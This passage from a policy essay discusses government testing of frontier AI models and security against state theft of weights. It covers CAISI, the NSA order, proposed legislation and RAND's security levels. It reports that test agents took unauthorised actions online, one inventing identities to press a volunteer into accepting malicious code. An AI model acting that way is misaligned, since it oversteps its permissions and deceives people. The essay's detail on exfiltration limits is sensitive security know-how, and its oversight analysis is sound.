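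Finally, a developer can give testers a copy of the weights. They can then use their own tools for as long as they like, without the developer seeing their questions. But the copy would not include the training data, or the filters and monitoring that the developer runs alongside the model. So officials with only the weights could know less about the safety of the public service than testers who visited the developer and had no copy.

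### What CAISI and UK AISI do now

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, had agreements with five developers by May 2026 and had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, some of them on models that were never released, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and later renegotiated their terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. Developers may give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and CAISI can also test models after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

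This kind of access has produced useful results without the testers holding the weights. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The company also gave UK AISI helpful-only models and unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, and received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

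Time is often a tighter limit. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a few days, testers can run existing tests and look for obvious flaws, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

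Testers also depend on what developers choose to tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, source code, training data and internal test results as highly limited. A copy of the weights would give testers access to the model internals but not to the other three.

UK AISI's work also shows that testing itself carries risks. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. A government that ran a transferred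 copy of a model would have to contain it without the developer's engineers watching.

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, so an administration could reshape or close it without a vote. In June 2026 Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte led a House draft bill that would put CAISI into law with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

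### The June 2026 order and the NSA's secret test

On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave the NSA the leading role in testing AI models. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed several agencies to build a classified test of how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting officials who include the director of CISA but not the head of the standards institute that contains CAISI.

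Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Thirty days include about 21 working days, so the full period would just meet the European standard. The access must come with appropriate protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, limits on use, and safeguards against insider threats.

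The order does not specify whether "access" means a hosted model or a copy. It also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence, and it gives nobody enforceable rights against the government. A lab that wanted to stop the NSA from using a test model in the agency's hacking operations would need a separate agreement forbidding it.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump adviser David Sacks said cutting this to 30 let labs comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. In the same article, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objects to the secret threshold. A company can decline to share its model, he wrote, but "You can't decline the label." The government also doesn't guarantee that it will tell developers how their models scored.

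Keeping the threshold secret makes some sense for security, because a public list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA could help attackers. But secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that officials could use their influence over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. His fear is reasonable given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, although no public evidence shows that the NSA has used the test this way.

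Voluntary access may also become difficult to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advised clients that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expected practice. It also noted that foreign developers might worry about submitting a model to an American intelligence agency. A European lab would have this problem with the NSA, and an American lab might have it with GCHQ, since each agency spies on foreigners. Testing also gives the NSA a third role, alongside protecting the labs and using their models.

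### Who can see the results

The administration had finished the voluntary framework by early August, but an official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any developer has agreed to transfer weights for testing, or what the promised limits on insiders are.

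On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts for national security, but asks for the standards, requirements and structure. The groups also argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller labs at a disadvantage.

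CAISI's own findings may also be harder to see. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two senior White House officials in June about press reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish where possible, and pointed to its public evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. His letter relies on a Wall Street Journal report, so it doesn't independently confirm the orders.

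Published results let other researchers check a government's claims. If officials said a model was too dangerous to release, a rival laboratory could repeat the test, and a judge could ask why the developer's results differed. Officials would have to withhold some details, such as working attack methods, but they could publish the type of test they ran, the access they had and how confident they were.

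White House officials told companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the programme does not cover open models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dario Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, but the administration wants the world to adopt American open models and sees heavy regulation as a threat to the industry.

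The government can test an open model after release without anyone's permission, because it can download the weights like everyone else. To test the model before release, it needs the developer's help, and early testing matters more for open models because nobody can recall them. Because this framework excludes open models, the testing programme it gives the United States covers only models that a company could still withdraw.

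### Could Congress make labs hand over weights?

One bill before Congress would let the government demand model weights. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for very large models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and provide, on request, any material the programme needed, which under Section 4 could include model weights, code and training data.

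A developer that refused could not deploy its model in interstate or foreign commerce, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Anthropic or OpenAI could afford the minimum fine of $365 million a year, but the ban on deployment would hurt them far more.

The secretary of energy could demand only materials "necessary to carry out the program". A lab could argue that its weights weren't necessary if testers could run the same experiments on its servers, and a court might have to decide. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no rules on where the department must store the weights, who may see them or when it must delete them, and it doesn't bar other agencies from using them. The department would also have to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation, so a lab might reasonably wonder whether weights handed over for testing would be used only for testing.

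The bill has not become law. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Its sponsors were still asking for a vote in mid-September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November elections. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

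Other proposals would require less. The ATOMIC Act, introduced in the House, would require developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years to give the Energy Department "secure access" to test for nuclear risks, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. Developers could meet that requirement with a hosted model, though the department might want a copy on a classified network. The bill would also protect trade secrets.

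Senate negotiators discussed a different approach in September, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, and let a company go to federal court if the government tried to block a release. Officials would have power over a dangerous model without holding a copy. Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules, because he thought existing powers were enough.

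### Evaluators who don't work for the government

A lab can also let outsiders check its work without involving an intelligence agency. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs place third-party evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic committed to doing so on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators who work inside a lab could follow a model through training instead of testing it for a few days before release. They might notice if the company submitted one version for testing and sold another, or if a manager ordered an unexplained change to the training data. Their value will depend on who chooses them, whether the company can dismiss them, and whom they may tell about a problem.

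Less than three weeks later, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of checks: technical controls, an internal team that verifies them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should, among other things, stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.

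Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. Each company could therefore choose its own auditor and agree on the tests with it, at least until the companies develop shared standards. This protects the labs' weights from officials, but leaves voters with a private auditor's word that a model is safe. If CAISI could inspect the auditors' methods and repeat some of their tests, the public would need to trust either side less.

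### Which aims need a copy?

The table gives a rough judgement of what officials need for each purpose, assuming the lab cooperates or a law requires it to.

| What officials want to find out | Access that should be enough | Do they need a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| What the public can make a model do | The public interface | No |
| How much harm a thief could do with it | A helpful-only version and fine-tuning | No |
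| Whether it has a hidden loyalty | Its internals and training records, on the lab's machines | No, but even the best methods may miss one |
| Whether the lab sells the model it submitted | A digital fingerprint and checks of the lab's servers | No, and a copy alone would not answer this |
| Whether it can help with secret weapons work | A sealed test site with cleared staff | Possibly a temporary one |
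| Whether an agency altered its own copy | The agency's copy and the original's fingerprint | The agency already has one |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes. Testers could record the fingerprint of the model they examined and later ask the lab to calculate it again on the servers that handle customer requests. They would still need an inspector, or hardware that reports what it is running, to confirm that the lab hadn't calculated it from a different file.

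Governments have the strongest case for holding a copy of a model when their test questions are secret. To check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an expert may need to ask about classified designs, and can't send those questions to a company's ordinary servers. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency dealt with this in 2024 by testing one of Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret environment. Such a test requires putting the model on a secure network, but the government doesn't have to keep it. Lab staff with security clearances could install the model, the agency could run its questions, and both could watch the machines being wiped afterwards.

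Even a temporary copy could leak, so officials should first check whether unclassified questions would be enough, as they often would be. For example, testing whether a model can find flaws in common software requires no secrets about weapons.

Officials might also want a copy of the weights in case a lab stopped cooperating. A lab that objected to the results could cut off testers' access to its servers halfway through an investigation. Congress could solve this more safely by making continued access a condition of selling the model. The lab would then lose money by obstructing the tests, and the government would not have a model it could use for something else.

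A copy that an agency holds for its own work also needs testing. A lab's embedded evaluators can't see what happens on a classified network, and the accord's auditors examine the companies' controls, not the Pentagon's. A fingerprint would show that officials had changed the model but not what they had changed, so outside inspectors with security clearances would have to examine the altered weights.

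## Which protections against friendly states could a lab adopt?

A friendly state could get a lab's model covertly, by recruiting an employee or breaking in. It could also get the model through a contract, which is lawful, or a legal order, which is lawful if valid, though the lab may contest it. Each route calls for different protections.

Most of the technical measures below come from RAND's benchmarks for SL3, SL4 and SL5. Each level includes everything in the lower levels. RAND mainly had criminals and foreign states in mind, but few of the measures depend on who the thief is.

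### Recruited employees

Recruiters can lie about who they work for. RAND points out that they can choose an identity to suit the employee's beliefs, for example by posing as a campaigner to someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Requiring staff to report every outside approach therefore works better than requiring them to report only approaches from listed hostile countries, even for a lab that worries only about hostile states.

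The main protection is to let few people copy the weights, and none of them alone. At SL3, RAND would allow 20 people to make copies. Another 50 could work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own code on them through a connection that limits what comes out. Each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so an engineer can't quietly remove the restrictions.

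The limit on output provides much of the protection. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, a single recruit would need about 42 years to remove a two-terabyte model compressed to half a terabyte. Using all 50 accounts that RAND suggests for this quota would cut the time to ten months, so the limit is much weaker against a conspiracy or an intruder who controls every account.

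Limits on output do little to protect training techniques, which an employee can carry in her head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection, the fourth of which requires two people to be present whenever anyone opens the most sensitive material. People in powerful jobs would rotate and take compulsory holidays, so that a stand-in might notice something odd. Staff with the most sensitive access would also disclose every relationship that could create a conflict of interest or a risk of coercion. That rule covers a former boss at the NSA as well as a cousin in a foreign ministry, so it could reveal ties that government vetting might count in an employee's favour.

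These measures slow research down. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, explains how in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the project, and if a lab compartmentalizes knowledge, fewer people look at each problem. He thinks most measures cause little disruption individually, but a lab that adopted all of them at once might lose half its speed, or its researchers might leave for a competitor, which he calls "simply untenable". He also rules out security clearances for everyone, because frontier labs rely on so many people who aren't American citizens.

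Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go much further at their top security level, which includes travel restrictions, living quarters on site and a ban on remote work on the most sensitive techniques. Few researchers with other job offers would accept these conditions.

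One inexpensive protection is to train staff to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. RAND cites a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest.

A carelessly written disclosure rule can obstruct lawful oversight. It could require an employee to report that she is talking in confidence to a congressional investigator, who might be investigating the lab itself. Even if she disclosed nothing, she could be identified by the monitoring programme that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for their fourth level, which combines building-entry logs, travel and the content of messages. A lab should exempt protected reports from the rule and forbid its security team to look for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from their second level upwards.

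### Contracts

A contract that limits how a government uses a model also needs to say who reads the logs. In its dealings with the Pentagon, Anthropic banned surveillance and autonomous weapons on a network where it couldn't read the prompts or the risk scores. The logs could go to a lab employee with a security clearance, or to the agency's inspector general (an internal watchdog), who would have to tell the lab about a breach even if the details stayed secret.

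The contract can also limit the number of copies. RAND's rule for a lab's own sites works here too. The number is fixed in advance, several people must approve each copy, and a record shows where each one went. The lab could insist that one approver be its own employee. When the contract ends, lab staff could watch the agency wipe the machines, though they couldn't be certain that nobody had made an unrecorded copy.

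Under RAND's SL4, third parties never get access to the weights, so a lab that followed it literally could not give an agency an ordinary copy. For SL5, RAND suggests a sealed, tamper-resistant device like those that guard the internet's most valuable encryption keys. The device would answer questions and allow limited retraining, but could not release the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of nobody who had built one. It might suit both sides, since the agency could use the model without a connection to the lab, but would have no file to copy or pass to an ally. The device would not stop officials from misusing the model.

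A lab uses up bargaining power to get these terms. The government may buy from a rival, and since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a limit on use can itself lead to exclusion from defence work. Officials may find rules about copies and deletion easier to accept, because they don't restrict what a commander can do with the model. The contract should also let courts, inspectors general and congressional committees see the logs. Otherwise the lab and the agency could keep a breach secret.

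### Legal orders

A lab cannot lawfully use its security measures to block a valid order. If it defied a court this way, it would risk fines or prosecution, and its staff might too. It can, however, make sure that the order reaches people who will read it critically and that someone outside the group handling it knows about it.

A lab could start by naming one office to receive government demands. Unless officials had a warrant to search the building, guards and data-centre technicians would send them to that office and hand over nothing on a spoken request. The lab's lawyers would then check which law the order relied on and whether testing or a hosted service would meet the government's need. If they decided to challenge the order, they would ask a court to suspend it during the case, because the delivery of a model is hard to undo. Lavabit lost its main argument because its owner had barely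 raised it at first, so a lab should prepare its objections before any order arrives. It also needs lawyers with security clearances, in case the government files its evidence in secret.

If the lab loses, its lawyers can still ask for a narrower order. A judge might require a sealed copy, a list of people who may use it, a single permitted purpose and a deletion date.

Requiring several people to approve copying the weights also helps here. Secrecy orders usually allow a company to tell its lawyers and the staff it needs to comply. If copying the weights takes an executive, a security reviewer and an engineer, all three have to know, and officials can't get the model by frightening one engineer.

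The lab's leaders could still agree to something improper. RAND calls this attack method "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of the executives cooperate, sometimes for money. Its example is Carnivore, a tool that the FBI used with court authorisation to monitor internet traffic around 2000. The experts gave an OC5 attacker more than an 80% chance of success with this method against an ordinary company with basic security. At SL4, RAND wants every employee to know how to go outside the company, for instance to the FBI, to report suspicious access that involves a senior person. An employee who suspects a federal agency needs another place to go, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee.

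Transparency reports, in which companies publish how many government demands they receive, are less useful for model weights than for customer data. American companies may report secret national security demands only in ranges, and the narrowest range starts at 0 to 99, so a report would not reveal a single order for a frontier model. A lab could do more good by publishing its procedure for handling such demands and, where secrecy rules allow, a list of the government bodies to which it has supplied copies of its models under contract.

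The procedure mostly helps oversight, because it puts the demand in front of a judge. But a lab could abuse it to stall a legitimate safety investigation, so the lab should set itself a short deadline for urgent requests about dangerous models.

### Covert break-ins

In 2024, RAND thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it expected the home state's intelligence service to be even harder to stop. A lab can still slow theft and keep evidence of it.

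For SL4, RAND recommends limiting outbound data in the hardware, for example with low-capacity cables. It suggests a cap of 5% of the size of the weights per year, although it says the figure needs more research. Under that cap, no more than 100 gigabytes of a two-terabyte model could leak each year. At that rate, a version compressed to half a terabyte would take five years to steal, by which time it would probably be obsolete. But RAND warns that a quarter of some models might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, and a quarter of the compressed version would take only 15 months. It therefore advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the file's size.

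At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave that network, and several people review whatever goes out. The limit covers data removed by any means, including disks and paper, so it applies to a spy who takes out a disk as well as to network transfers.

The cap is hard for a commercial service to work within, because its answers go out through the same cables. At about four bytes per token, 100 gigabytes is roughly 25 billion tokens, which a popular chatbot could use up quickly. The lab might have to split its service among many sites, each with its own cap and its own copy of the weights, and an intruder who got into all of them could steal the weights faster. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them "an incredibly useful prevention tool" that would barely affect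 legitimate work, while others expected them to fail and severely harm that work.

Brundage is fairly optimistic about protecting weights, but he thinks that protecting most training techniques would cost too much. In the system he describes, only approved kinds of question and answer could pass through the data centre's cables, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual would trigger a review. Several parties would have to sign off before weights left the building. He wants governments, charities and companies to share the cost by paying for research and publishing designs that every lab can use. Independent experts can also check published designs for back doors, which helps a lab that is wary of its own government.

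RAND also wants SL4 labs to send their logs over a one-way link to a separate network where nobody can edit them. A lab that suspected an American agency could show these logs to a judge. It could also plant a fake copy of the weights and watch for anyone who opened it, although many of RAND's experts doubted that such traps work. Even a working trap would not show which country sent the intruder.

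None of this need hinder government testers, who can run their analysis on the lab's machines and take away only the results.

| Route | Main measures | Main cost | What could still get through | Effect on lawful oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited employee | Few people with weight access, approval by several people, disclosure of risky ties to any country | Slower research, less privacy for staff | Several insiders acting together | Can expose whistleblowers unless the lab exempts them |
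| Contract | Limits on use and copies, logs with a named reader, witnessed deletion | Lost sales or exclusion from defence work | Misuse on a network the lab can't see | Helps if inspectors and Congress can read the logs |
| Legal order | One office for demands, legal review, court challenge, published procedure | Legal fees, friction with officials | A valid order | Puts demands before a judge, but could delay urgent inquiries |
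| Covert break-in | Capped outbound data, isolated networks, logs nobody can edit | A less flexible service | A patient top-tier service | Little, if testers work on the lab's machines |

### Three positions a lab could take

A lab could plan for friendly states exactly as it plans for any other attacker. The argument is that a lab cannot recall a stolen model, and a single election can change what a government wants to do with one. A lab that hopes to stop Chinese intelligence must aim for SL5 anyway, so adding the NSA or GCHQ to its list of attackers would require few extra protections.

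Screening staff for ties to friendly governments is the difficult part. Even at SL4, RAND recommends that at least ten members of the security team have hands-on experience of state-level hacking, in both attack and defence. In the United States, many people with that background probably gained it in the NSA or the armed forces. A lab that treated service there like service in Chinese intelligence would turn away some of the best candidates for its security team. It would also offend agencies that warn it about spying by other states.

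Alternatively, a lab could adopt only measures that apply regardless of nationality. It would not have to decide which governments were friendly, a judgement that security staff are poorly placed to make and that may be out of date within a year. Chinese-born researchers, on whom the labs depend, would face the same rules as everyone else. The lab could justify almost every technical measure in the table as protection against foreign spies and criminals, so officials would have little reason to take offence.

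Some decisions can't be neutral. A lab that lets the government vet its staff or recommend its hardware has already decided to trust that government. A lab also has to choose whom to call about an intruder. Neutrality is still the best starting point of the three positions, because it gives the most protection without a dispute with the government. But it needs to be supplemented with a procedure for legal orders and an outside contact who doesn't report to the president.

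The remaining option is to deliberately exclude friendly states from the security plan and say so publicly. A lab has limited money and patience for security, and it may do more good by using both against attackers whom no court restrains. Supporters of this option could add that an elected government should answer to judges and legislators for how it obtains a model, and that a company's security measures are a poor substitute for that oversight. Stating the exclusion openly also lets foreign customers and legislators judge the gap for themselves. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it listed the attackers that its ASL-3 standard did not cover and gave its reasons.

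But if a lab publicly excludes friendly states from its security planning, thieves learn where its defenses are weak. The exclusion could also drive away foreign governments that don't want their data on servers open to American spies, and it offers no protection if a friendly agency copies a model and then loses it to a hostile one. A lab that took this position should at least keep the neutral measures, which it needs against everyone else.

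Suppose an engineer reports that a former colleague, now at an allied intelligence service, asked her over dinner how the lab stores its weights. A lab whose security plan covers friendly states would treat this as a recruitment attempt and investigate it. So would a lab with neutral rules, because it investigates every such approach. A lab that had excluded friendly states from its plan might pass the report to the FBI and leave the two governments to settle it. If the colleague worked for the NSA, the lab that had excluded friendly states would have no plan. The lab with neutral rules would know how to record the approach, but it wouldn't know whom to tell unless it had an outside contact.
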